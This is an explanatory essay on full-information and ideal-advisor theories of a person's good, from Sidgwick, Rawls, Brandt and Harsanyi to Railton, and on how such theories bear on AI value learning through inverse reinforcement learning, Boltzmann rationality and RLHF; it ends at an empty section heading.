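# Full-information and ideal-advisor accounts of a person's good, and their use in value learning

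## What people want, what is good for them, and what a value learner infers

Full-information accounts in moral philosophy hold that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. Writers on the subject call this better-informed version of the person the idealized self, and the person as they are now the actual self. In some versions, including Peter Railton's, the idealized self is an ideal advisor, and what is good for the person depends on what this advisor would want the actual self to seek in their actual situation.

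Full-information and ideal-advisor theories address the old question of what makes a life go well for the person living it. They have a newer use in value learning, because developers train many AI systems on records of what people choose or say they prefer, and people sometimes choose things that are bad for them. A full-information account defines a person's good in terms of that person's own psychology, so it might offer a way to infer what is good for people from these records.

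### Wanting something and its being good

The gap between the two is easy to see in a case from Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, and in fact it holds petrol. Does he have a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it? Williams thought it very odd to say that he does. If the man drinks, his desire and his belief together explain why, and relative to the belief he has acted rationally. But on Williams's view a desire gives no reason to act when the desire itself depends on a false belief, or when the person is wrong about what would satisfy it. (The paper's larger argument is about whether anyone can have a reason that connects with none of their motives. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, counts the paper among the most influential in ethics and holds that its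 readers have all misunderstood that argument. The petrol case does not depend on who is right.)

Williams was writing about reasons, but his case also applies to welfare. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle, but it would be bad for him.

Williams pointed out that the man's desire can be described in two ways, as a desire to drink what is in this bottle or as a desire to drink gin. Learning what is in the bottle would remove the first desire but not the second. Philosophers make a related distinction between intrinsic desires, which are for something for its own sake, and instrumental desires, which are for something as a means to something else. The man wants the contents of the bottle as a means to drinking gin, and he may want gin only as a means to its taste or to a pleasant evening. Facts about means most readily change instrumental desires. It is less obvious whether more information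 would also change intrinsic desires. Williams thought that deliberation can do more than find better means to what a person already wants, because someone who imagines an outcome more concretely may lose the desire for it or gain a new desire.

People can make bad choices without being mistaken about the facts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. This person may know everything about tobacco. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds adaptive preferences, an example he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. People who have had few opportunities may come to want little because they have reconciled themselves to what they have. Being "fully informed" is not enough in cases like these, so the definitions add "and rational".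 Much of the later argument is about what "rational" may include.

"Good" here means good for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry calls this prudential value and distinguishes it from moral value. A gift to a development charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but whether giving it was good for the donor is an open question. Gabriel notes that even if stealing is in my interest, it does not follow that I may steal. So a theory of a person's good does not by itself settle how anyone should treat that person. One could believe that experts know far better than you do what is good for you, and still believe that nobody may interfere with your life on that ground.

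The distinction matters when learning about people from their choices, because people act on much besides their own welfare. Williams included personal loyalties and non-egoistic projects among a person's motives. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) separate "welfare preferences", which concern only how one's own life goes, from all-things-considered preferences, which also include moral and social concerns. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. These answers are some evidence about the users' enjoyment, but poor evidence about whether they think such a model should be available, all things considered.

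### How a value learner works

The practice of inferring people's good from their choices is older than AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, welfare economists found pleasure and pain hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so they came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, and took choices to reveal those preferences. AI researchers inherited much of this approach. A value learner is an AI system that infers what to pursue from human choices, judgments or other evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, which recovers an objective from behaviour that is optimal for it. Ng and Russell brought the idea into AI in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which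 gives each outcome a number, and the system finds behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function.

Many kinds of behaviour can serve as evidence of what a person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, list demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two options, pushing a robot's arm away, and switching the robot off. Even a row of shoes by the door is evidence, because somebody lined them up. They propose treating all of these as choices from a set of options, which the person may never have spelled out. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over leaving it running.

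People do not always take the best option, so the learner also needs a model of how choices depend on reward. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard. In a form that makes the person's beliefs explicit, it is

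$$P(c \mid R, b) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_b[R(c)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_b[R(c')]\right)}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person picks, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of available options, and $c'$ ranges over that set. $R$ is the hidden reward function, and $b$ represents the person's beliefs as probabilities for the different ways the world might be. $\mathbb{E}_b[R(c)]$ is the expected reward of option $c$, the average reward of its possible outcomes weighted by those probabilities. The rationality parameter $\beta$ runs from zero to infinity. At zero the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, nearly all the probability goes to the option with the highest expected reward. The probability of a choice is proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{expected reward})$, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

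Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, uses a simple case of this. People compare two outputs and say which is better. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two rewards matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual version in effect sets $\beta$ to 1.

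Suppose that for the man with the bottle a gin and tonic has a reward of 2, a glass of petrol has a reward of −100, leaving the glass alone has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. He is certain that the bottle holds gin, so the expected reward of drinking is 2, and the model gives a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88, that he drinks. If he knew that it held petrol, the expected reward would be −100 and the probability would be practically zero. Now suppose a learner observes him drinking without knowing $R$. If its model assumes that he knows what is in the bottle, the evidence favours the hypotheses that he likes petrol or that he chooses more or less at random. If its model allows for false beliefs, a taste for gin explains the same act.

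The learner uses Bayes' rule. It starts with prior probabilities for different reward functions, raises the probability of those under which the observed choices were likely, and lowers the rest. Evans and colleagues inferred reward, beliefs and biases together in this way, using simulated agents that look for a place to eat on a small grid of streets. When an agent took a long way round and a noodle shop on the map was closed, one explanation their model found was that the agent liked noodles and did not know about the closure. In another test, the agent ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the third. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which gives disproportionate weight to rewards close at hand, assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, even though it had chosen doughnuts more often. A model without that allowance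 inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it varied with the researchers' prior assumption about how noisy the agent was.

Researchers differ on how detailed a learner's model of human bias must be. Evans and colleagues warn that a model which treats a systematic bias as random noise may conclude that people do not want what the bias keeps them from getting. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, however, reports that such a model can approximate many known biases, provided the learner estimates the rationality level $\beta$ from data. It also reports that the harmful error is to assume that people are more rational than they are.

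### Two readings of the reward

None of this defines $R$. It is a latent target, a quantity the learner is supposed to estimate but does not observe, and there are at least two views of what it could be.

On a descriptive reading, $R$ summarizes what moves the person, and the learner is wrong only if it misdescribes the person's motivation. On a realist reading, there is a fact about what is good for the person and $R$ is an estimate of it, so a learner could describe someone's motives perfectly and still be mistaken. Suppose two learners agree about the smoker's psychology, including that he craves cigarettes and wishes to quit. The descriptive reading leaves them nothing to disagree about, but on the realist reading they can still disagree about whether a cigarette would be good for him this evening, and at most one of them is right.

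AI researchers often leave the choice between these readings open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain of "slippage" in the use of the word "reward" for the intrinsic desirability of a state, its merely instrumental value, a biological learning signal and a goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats the flexibility as an advantage and lets the target depend on the technique. Standard inverse reinforcement learning recovers revealed preferences (those that behaviour displays), while methods that try to strip out cognitive biases aim at informed preferences (those the person would have with better information and reasoning). Informed preferences are hard to assign to either reading. They are still psychological facts about a person, though hypothetical ones. Proponents of full-information accounts hold that they are also facts about the person's good, and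 critics deny this.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still finding out what they like. At each moment the person acts, with some noise, on a current estimate of their reward, and the estimate converges over time on a "true" reward. The notation is ambiguous about whether "true" means what the person will settle on wanting or what is in fact good for them, and the mathematics works equally well either way.

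Perhaps neither reading fits RLHF as developers practise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who compare outputs are mostly judging how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not how it would affect their own lives. A reward model trained on such judgments estimates how well outputs meet that standard, and we would need a further argument to draw conclusions from it about what is good for anyone.

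*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the click.

### From data about wants to claims about good

Gabriel states the obstacle in general terms. What people do and believe is one matter and what they ought to do is another, people can be mistaken, and so no quantity of data about human choices solves the problem by itself. Full-information accounts suggest a way round this for the narrower question of a person's own good. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

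1. What is good for a person is what their idealized self would want for them.
2. What the idealized self would want is a fact about the person's psychology and circumstances.
3. Evidence, including the person's choices, can support inferences to facts of that kind.

If all three premises are true, a value learner with enough evidence and a good enough model could estimate what is good for a person. The first premise is the philosophical one, and no data could establish it. Anyone who accepts it can treat what is good for a person as a question about psychology, though a hard one.

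The argument works for the man with the petrol. The learner fits his reward function $R$, replaces his beliefs about the bottle with the truth, and computes that he would then leave the glass alone. This procedure changes only his beliefs $b$ and holds $R$ fixed. If Williams was right that fuller imagination can create and destroy desires, the idealized self may have a different $R$ from the actual self, and correcting the beliefs will not be enough to find it.

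Premise 1 is attractive because it ties a person's good to something that could motivate that person. Philosophers call this requirement the internalism constraint, and rival accounts have trouble meeting it. But some critics doubt that one mind could know and compare all the lives a person might lead, as the idealized self apparently must. Others ask why the wishes of someone so changed should have authority over the actual person. Gabriel raises Hume's worry that someone with full information and sound reasoning about means could still have any end at all, including self-harm. Some theories of well-being don't use an idealized self at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry agrees with Aristotle that we want to write a great novel because we think it a good thing to do. On this view, accounts that start from the desire get the order of explanation backwards.

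Premise 2 faces two main objections. The indeterminacy objection is that many ways of idealizing a person are equally admissible, differing, for instance, in the order in which the person learns things, and that they lead to different wants. There would then be no single fact about what the idealized self wants. The bootstrapping objection is that even if a particular procedure gave one answer, someone would have to choose that procedure. If choosing the right one already requires a view about what is good for people, the fact is no longer purely psychological, and the argument assumes part of what it was meant to establish.

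The dispute over premise 3 is about identifiability, or whether even unlimited data of the available kind could single out one answer. As Ng and Russell noted in 2000, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the learner needs assumptions about human rationality to choose among them. Those assumptions must be strong, because under premise 3 the learner has to draw conclusions about an idealized self from choices that were all made by an actual one.

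## Informed desire as a person's good: Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Harsanyi

The idea that a person's good is what they would want if fully informed is well over a century old. Henry Sidgwick reached it in *The Methods of Ethics* by revising a cruder view, taken from Hobbes, that a man's good is whatever he desires.

Sidgwick argued that a man's good is not simply what he desires, even if we count only what he desires for its own sake and for himself. A man may want champagne that he knows is sure to disagree with him. Sidgwick says the bad effects are "fore-seen" but not "fore-felt", so knowing about them does too little to change what he wants. Other things disappoint us when we get them. Sidgwick therefore appealed to what a person would want if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having the thing would be like, and if he judged the thing attainable.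 He added the second condition because prudent people try not to want fine weather or great wealth when these are out of their power, but still think them just as good.

A person's good on the whole, unlike the good of a thing taken by itself, also depends on consequences. Sidgwick noticed that a man may fail to act for his own good and never regret it, because some ways of living change what people want. He may live contentedly until death as a "contented pig" when he could have been something better. Sidgwick's formula therefore identifies a man's future good on the whole with what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realized them in imagination. Using his present desires avoids the problem for a man who has not yet sunk into such a life. For someone who already has, it avoids the problem only if a vivid view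 of other lives would revive his better desires.

Sidgwick was unsure whether a person's good is what he ought to want or only what he would want. He thought the informed-desire formula an admissible account of "good", and he stressed that its ideal element was "entirely interpretable in terms of fact, actual or hypothetical", with no judgment of value and no "dictate of Reason". Yet he found it closer to common sense to hold, with the eighteenth-century moralist Joseph Butler, that the calm desire for one's own good has authority over other desires. So he offered another definition, on which my good is what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider.

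The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. A man might see his whole future clearly and still not care what happens to him after sixty. On the factual definition, his later years count for little in his good, but on the other they may count fully, because Sidgwick thought rational conduct requires equal concern for every moment of one's life.

### Rawls's plan of life

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) adopts the factual formula and applies it to whole plans of life. Some plans are plainly better than others, for instance because they achieve everything a rival plan would and more. Rawls calls the rules for such cases counting principles. These principles leave many plans unranked, and the person must then decide which ends they want most. The rational plan is the one the person would choose with "deliberative rationality", after careful reflection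 on all the relevant facts and on what it would be like to carry out each plan.

Rawls assumes that this chooser makes no errors of reasoning, has no misconceptions about what they really want, and can rank any two plans, or be indifferent between them, without circular preferences. As a principle of rational choice, the chooser also gives no part of life less weight merely because it lies in the future, which rules out the man who does not care about life after sixty. Rawls therefore adopts Sidgwick's factual formula and includes some of Sidgwick's "reason" in the description of the chooser.

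Rawls holds that the plan someone would choose with full information is objectively rational and determines their real good. A plan that makes the best of the information they have is only subjectively rational. It may turn out badly, but in his view they have no cause to reproach themselves if it does. They also don't need to search for the best plan, since deliberation takes time and a satisfactory plan is often good enough.

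Rawls accepts the consequences of leaving the content of the plan to the person. He imagines a man, clever enough to earn his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as that the man acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. But if this is the man's nature and cannot feasibly be changed, Rawls concludes that a plan centred on counting grass is good for him.

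### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Neither Sidgwick nor Rawls explains how to realize a fact "adequately" in imagination. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt drew on the clinical psychology of his day to propose a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person confronts a desire by repeatedly representing relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it could not survive.

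Brandt hoped to screen out several kinds of desire, including aversions that have spread from an untypical childhood experience. Suppose a woman of thirty was bitten when she was four by an unusually vicious dog, the only dog she had ever met. She does not expect dogs to bite her now, but she dislikes having them near. Her aversion is intrinsic in Brandt's sense, because it would persist even if she gave no thought to consequences.

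To test the aversion, she would gather the relevant facts, such as that most dogs are friendly, that the one that bit her was unusual, and that many people enjoy a dog's company. She would picture these facts repeatedly, as vividly as she could, at moments when they could affect the aversion, such as when a friend's dog comes into the room. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, describes this treatment as partly a training in discrimination, which undoes associations that a child formed by generalizing. By Brandt's definition, the aversion is irrational if it would fade under this treatment, whether or not anyone carries it out.

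Rawls credits Brandt for his own remarks on desires of this kind, but uses them differently. He thinks learning where an aversion came from often weakens it, but if the aversion fits well into the person's plan of life, he counts it as perfectly rational despite its origin.

In Brandt's therapy, no one may sway the patient by their prestige, use evaluative language, offer rewards or punishments, or put her into an artificial state of relaxation. According to Sennett, Brandt believed that each of these could introduce somebody's values. He wanted to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired", and so criticize desires using only facts and logic. If a therapist could tell the woman that a life without animals is a poor one, her later desires might reflect the therapist's opinion. A definition of "good" in terms of those desires would then already contain a judgment about what is good.

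Sennett doubts that Brandt's test excludes everything except facts and logic. Repetition, vividness and good timing are neither, and we do not usually need them to believe something. Brandt could reply that the champagne drinker already has the right belief and lacks only a vivid sense of what it means. Sennett's doubt about the evidence is harder to answer. Many therapies that work combine information with relaxation or hypnosis, so their success does not show that information alone would change desires. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that the test also contains values, since the test ranks the cognitive above the intuitive and self-scrutiny above spontaneity, but the chapter accepts this much as a condition of any rational dialogue. The test also requires the patient to consider all the available relevant information. Velleman (1988) objects that the same facts can be represented in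 more than one way.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who held that a society should maximize the average of its members' utilities, so he had to say which preferences those utilities represent. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy: in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Because people can want things that are bad for them, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour displays, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

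In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi renames them "informed" preferences. In an example that resembles the man with the petrol, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that he wrongly believes is the best. Harsanyi admits that anyone who applies the definition to Ron can use only the best information they have themselves, so two observers who know different things may ascribe different informed preferences to him.

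Another example is a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Is caviar good for him now? Harsanyi answers that the man has an informed preference for caviar with a trained palate, but not with his present one. The example shows why it matters whether we ask what an informed person would want for himself or what he would want for his uninformed self. Railton uses the second question in his ideal-advisor account.

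Harsanyi also thought that some true preferences should not count in social decisions. In the essay in Sen and Williams's collection he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, which he defines as

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $U_i$ is the utility of person $i$. Take a society of two in which Adam would gain 5 units by humiliating Ben, and Ben would lose 3. Average utility would rise by 1, and the theory would recommend the humiliation. If we leave out Adam's malicious pleasure, the average falls by 1.5.

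This exclusion brings in a moral standard, as Harsanyi openly acknowledges. He argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards Adam, however great, could not oblige us to help him hurt Ben. But this standard governs what society should promote, and Harsanyi allows that antisocial preferences may be true preferences. On his account, then, humiliating Ben might still be good for Adam. Readers may dislike this result, but it follows from separating a person's good from what is morally right. Because $W$ excludes antisocial preferences, it no longer measures how well off people are on average. In a note to the essay, Harsanyi concedes that utilitarians still lack a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

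In the later paper, Harsanyi makes a less obvious exclusion by requiring that informed preferences also be genuine. This rules out compulsive hand-washing, which he thinks is contrary to the person's deeper preferences, and tastes that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable. These exclusions change the account of the person's own good. He treats Rawls's grass-counter the same way, arguing that the more pointless behaviour seems, the more likely it is that a psychological disturbance explains it. This may be a sound rule of thumb for diagnosis, but it relies on what seems pointless to an observer, who then comes close to judging the man's life by standards other than his own.

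### The case for informed desire

These four writers had different aims. Sidgwick, for example, was looking for the meaning of "good", while Brandt wanted to replace the word with something clearer. But their accounts have the same attractions.

Informed-desire accounts explain how people can be wrong about their own good without making anyone else the authority on it. Ron is wrong about his medicine by the standard of his own wish to get well. Harsanyi describes a gifted young man, Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer might rightly think that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job. But if Peter has no desire to be guided by a ranking of the two subjects' intrinsic value, Harsanyi sees no rational ground for telling him that he chose wrongly because mathematics ranks higher.

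The accounts also explain why the same thing can be good for one creature and worthless to another. Harsanyi points out that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures that could not enjoy company, even if they understood that companions can be useful. He thinks our shared desires explain why friendship is good for us. He is arguing against the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that we desire such things because we understand that they are good.

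These accounts also posit no facts about value beyond facts about psychology. In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi dismisses G. E. Moore's theory that valuable states of mind have special "nonnatural qualities" as old-fashioned metaphysics. The accounts keep this advantage only if they can describe the idealization without using any values. Brandt saw this, which is why he strictly limited what the therapist may do.

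### Desires that survive because they are entrenched

A serious objection to Brandt's strictness is that a desire may survive exposure to the facts either because it is well founded or because it is too deeply ingrained for facts to change. Suppose two women have the same history with the same vicious dog, but its bite affected one of them more deeply. Cognitive psychotherapy would remove the weaker aversion and leave the stronger one. Brandt's definition therefore makes the first irrational and the second rational, although neither is better founded.

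Brandt admitted, in a passage Sennett quotes, that some desires resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these "qualify as rational" by his definition. Sennett thinks this should have troubled Brandt more. An alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, and who knows exactly why, may still want to drink. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* traces the problem to Brandt's decision to count a desire as rational if it survives "for whatever reason". Brandt could have required that it survive because the person recognizes it as rational, but then he would have needed an independent account of what makes a desire rational.

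One reply is that "rational" means very little here. Sennett quotes an early paper in which Brandt explains that a rational desire is merely one that is not irrational to have, and Sennett suggests putting desires that the therapy would not affect in a separate class of non-rational desires. This makes the label less misleading, but it does not help with the alcoholic's good if "good" means "rationally desired" and his craving still counts as rational.

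A better reply is that the alcoholic has other desires. He presumably also wants his family back, and would still want this if he knew the facts. What is good for him on the whole depends on what he would choose with all his desires in view, as Sidgwick and Rawls hold, and he might not choose to drink. Harsanyi makes a similar point about Jack, a heavy smoker who has decided to quit but keeps smoking. Jack's desire to smoke may feel stronger and may control what he does, but he may still prefer to quit, as he shows by seeking medical help. This seems right about Jack and many addicts. The reply doesn't help with cases like the contented pig, where no strong desire competes with the entrenched one.

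According to Sennett, the philosopher Norman Daniels thought that Brandt should allow more powerful techniques against clearly mistaken desires. But someone would first have to decide which desires are clearly mistaken, and Brandt's test was supposed to settle that. Drugs and conditioning can also remove desires that have nothing wrong with them.

Harsanyi would drop the survival test. He asks why an addict should rely on "an arbitrary psychological procedure" to determine whether his habit is a problem, when he could use his own considered judgment. If the addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, whatever therapy might do to the craving. But if by "better off" the addict means "better for me", the account is circular, because it defines a person's good using the person's own idea of their good. Harsanyi can avoid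 the circle by saying that the addict prefers, on reflection, a life without the drug. Then the objection returns, because reflective preferences can be entrenched too. Someone brought up to believe that their own comfort does not matter may know all the facts, think carefully, and still prefer to go without it.

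## Railton's ideal advisor and the reduction of a person's interests

Peter Railton published his version of the full-information account in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. Brandt had asked which of a person's desires would survive exposure to the facts. Railton drew on this work but asked instead what the person, once fully informed, would want their uninformed self to want.

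Railton also hoped to show that a person's good is part of the natural world. In *Facts and Values*, he answers the argument that facts and values should be separated because values would be metaphysically "queer". In *Moral Realism*, he replies that learning about values through causal contact with them would be odd if values were a separate kind of thing, but not if they consisted of natural facts. He therefore sets two conditions for treating a person's good as real. The first, independence, is that it has its features whether or not anyone believes it does or has good reason to. The second, feedback, is that we can interact with it in ways that shape what we think and do.

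### From wants to interests

Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable. He is homesick, has an upset stomach, and craves a tall glass of milk. He is also dehydrated, which tourists often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and his dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness.

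Railton calls a want or desire, conscious or not, a subjective interest. Lonnie has a subjective interest in milk. Railton compares wanting something to finding it sweet. Saying that sugar tastes sweet to me means that it ordinarily produces a certain sensation in me, and it does so because of what sugar is like, what I am like and the conditions in which I taste it. Railton calls these underlying facts the reduction basis. The reduction basis of Lonnie's craving presumably includes his homesickness and the milk he drank as a child.

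Subjective interests can't be the whole of a person's good, because they often come from ignorance or confusion. Railton therefore imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of Lonnie's body, psychology, circumstances and history, including the laws of nature that apply to them, and no tendency to make mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in Lonnie's actual condition, rather than what he wants now. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie will find clear fluids distasteful and what will happen if Lonnie goes on without them. He would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want the fluids, or at least to act as if he did. So Lonnie has what Railton calls an objectified subjective interest in clear fluids.

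This interest has its own reduction basis, made up of the facts about Lonnie that Lonnie-Plus would use in reaching his view. They include Lonnie's dehydration, his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and the effects and availability of various drinks. Because of these facts, Railton says, Lonnie has an objective interest in clear fluids. Railton then defines something as non-morally good for a person at a given time if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest whose reduction basis exists at that time.

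Something is intrinsically good for a person if it is in their objective interest without reference to any other objective interest. Clear fluids are not intrinsically good for Lonnie, because he needs them only to recover. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) takes health to be the intrinsic good in this case. Railton also distinguishes "a good" for someone from "the good" for them, which is what their idealized self would favour on balance. The comfort of a familiar taste may be a good for Lonnie, but it does not outweigh the harm of making his stomach worse.

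Railton's idealized self has to be rational only about means. Unlike Rawls's chooser, Lonnie-Plus does not have to give later years full weight. Railton accepts that some people may have objective interests in wrong or repulsive things. He would rather call such ends immoral or aesthetically worthless than deny that they could be part of anyone's good.

### Why the idealized self gives advice

Lonnie-Plus, Lonnie's idealized self, wants no more information for himself because he knows he already has all of it. If Lonnie's good were whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, learning more would not be good for Lonnie, even though he badly needs to know more. Railton uses this example to explain why the idealized self must consider the actual self's situation. Philosophers call the mistake he is avoiding the conditional fallacy, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes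 his account as designed to avoid it.

The change also helps with the informed alcoholic whose craving passes Brandt's test. Railton can say that the alcoholic's idealized self might want his actual self to be rid of the craving, even if the idealized self still felt it. This depends on the idealized self having some other want that counts against drinking. If everything he cared about favoured drinking, Railton's account would give the same answer as Brandt's.

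An idealized self may also be psychologically unable to set aside his present wants when he imagines being in the actual self's place. Railton admits this and treats it as a problem of measurement. Giving people enough information to find out their objective interests may change the people in ways that distort the result, much as asking people about their preferences can affect the preferences they express. He says that we need a "perturbation theory" to correct for such effects, but does not supply one. But to call this a measurement problem, he must assume that there is something to measure apart from what the idealized self would say.

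### What makes something good for a person

A critic might object that Lonnie-Plus does not exist, and that an imaginary being's wants cannot make anything good for a real person. Railton agrees. On his view, the reduction basis makes it true that Lonnie has an objective interest in clear fluids, and this interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would want what he does, not the other way around.

Railton draws an analogy with radioactive decay. Suppose that someone who knew all the relevant physics would assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. If there are objective probabilities, this person would choose one fifth because the physical facts and the laws of quantum mechanics give the event that probability. The person's judgment does not determine the probability. Similarly, what Lonnie-Plus would want is a sign of what is good for Lonnie.

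This is a good answer to the complaint about imaginary wants. The facts in the reduction basis are real and present, and unlike the wants of an imaginary person, they can have effects. For example, Lonnie feels worse after drinking milk because of the state of his body. Railton suggests that we might eventually drop Lonnie-Plus. If we had a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, we could apply it to the facts about Lonnie and work out his interests directly.

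Physicists can specify which facts fix the probability that a uranium atom will decay without mentioning an ideally informed observer. We have no comparable theory of a person's interests, so the analogy with uranium is incomplete. Lonnie's shoe size is a fact about him, but it isn't part of the reduction basis of his interest in fluids, because Lonnie-Plus would not use it. For now, we have to pick out the relevant facts by asking how an idealized self would use them, even though the idealized self may not be what makes anything good.

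Zhuang argues that the reduction fails for intrinsic interests. He imagines David, who is also miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, which is broadcasting only boring news. David does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment, and Zhuang supposes that listening to music is intrinsically good for him. Zhuang thinks Railton has three possible ways to explain how we could know that David-Plus, his ideal advisor, would want him to go to the festival, and that none of them works.

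Perhaps we cannot know what David-Plus wants David to seek unless we already know that music is good for David, which Zhuang thinks would make the account circular. But this confuses how we find out what is good for David with what makes it good. Zhuang anticipates this reply and answers that David's good would then depend on what David thinks is good for him. That doesn't follow, since what David-Plus wants David to seek need not depend on anyone's belief about David's good.

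Perhaps we can tell instead from David's present love of music. Zhuang objects that David's good would then depend on his state of mind, when Railton had promised independence. But Railton says that the value he is describing is human value and exists only because humans do. He claims only that it is independent of our opinions about it, as a person's weight is, even though weight depends partly on past choices.

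In Zhuang's last case, which is harder for Railton, David has no feeling for music now, and only David-Plus, who knows what music can be like, would love it. Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that going to the festival would be good for David. Railton can reply that David-Plus would know David would be bored, and would recommend going only if David could come to enjoy the music or gain something else from it. This answers the case as Zhuang describes it, but if David-Plus recommended the festival because of an ideal that David does not share, David could still ask why he should care.

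### How wants come to follow interests

If objective interests are real, they should help explain things. Railton introduces a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad soon feels better and Lonnie does not, although both drank what they wanted. Railton says this is because Tad's wants were closer to his interests. The two men's beliefs about their interests cannot explain the difference instead, because Lonnie might have been certain that milk was what he needed, and it would still have made him ill.

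Interests may also explain how wants change. Suppose Lonnie gives in, drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still looking for something familiar, he buys two bottles of 7-Up, and within a few hours his mood improves. He buys more and feels much better the next morning. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up, a local lime soda, or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After several such trips, he has come to want clear liquids when he feels this way and to dislike milk.

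This can happen even if Lonnie knows nothing about dehydration and thinks, say, that 7-Up brings him luck. Railton calls the process the wants/interests mechanism. People act on their wants, the results feel good or bad, and over time people tend to keep the wants that they can satisfy and that turn out well. Railton thinks something like this mechanism must exist, because wants rather than instincts drive most human behaviour. If meeting their basic needs had not made our ancestors more likely to feel good, they would not have survived long.

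The mechanism can also affect interests that are not basic needs. A student who thinks mathematics suits him may take courses in both mathematics and philosophy and come to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. A worker who becomes a manager may be less inclined to respond to employees' grievances than he once wanted managers to be. The second example shows that an interest can come with a social role.

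Railton draws several qualified predictions from this:

- People will usually judge their own interests better than others can.
- They will judge them better as they gain experience and general knowledge.
- People with similar personal and social characteristics will tend to have similar values.
- People will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well, as it does when no specialist knowledge is needed.

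Railton says he is in no position to pronounce these predictions correct, but notes that they agree with widely held views. This agreement is weak support, since he almost certainly knew of those views when he made the predictions.

It is also unclear whether interests add anything to the explanation, since a doctor could explain why Lonnie stayed ill by mentioning only milk and dehydration. Railton compares interests to chemical valence, an atom's capacity to combine with others. Physics can account for valence, but chemists still use the idea because it brings many reactions under one pattern. Interests might likewise let us describe what happened to Lonnie, the student and the new manager in the same way. However, valence belongs to a theory that makes detailed predictions, and Railton claims only that a comparable theory of interests may be possible.

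### Addiction and deprivation

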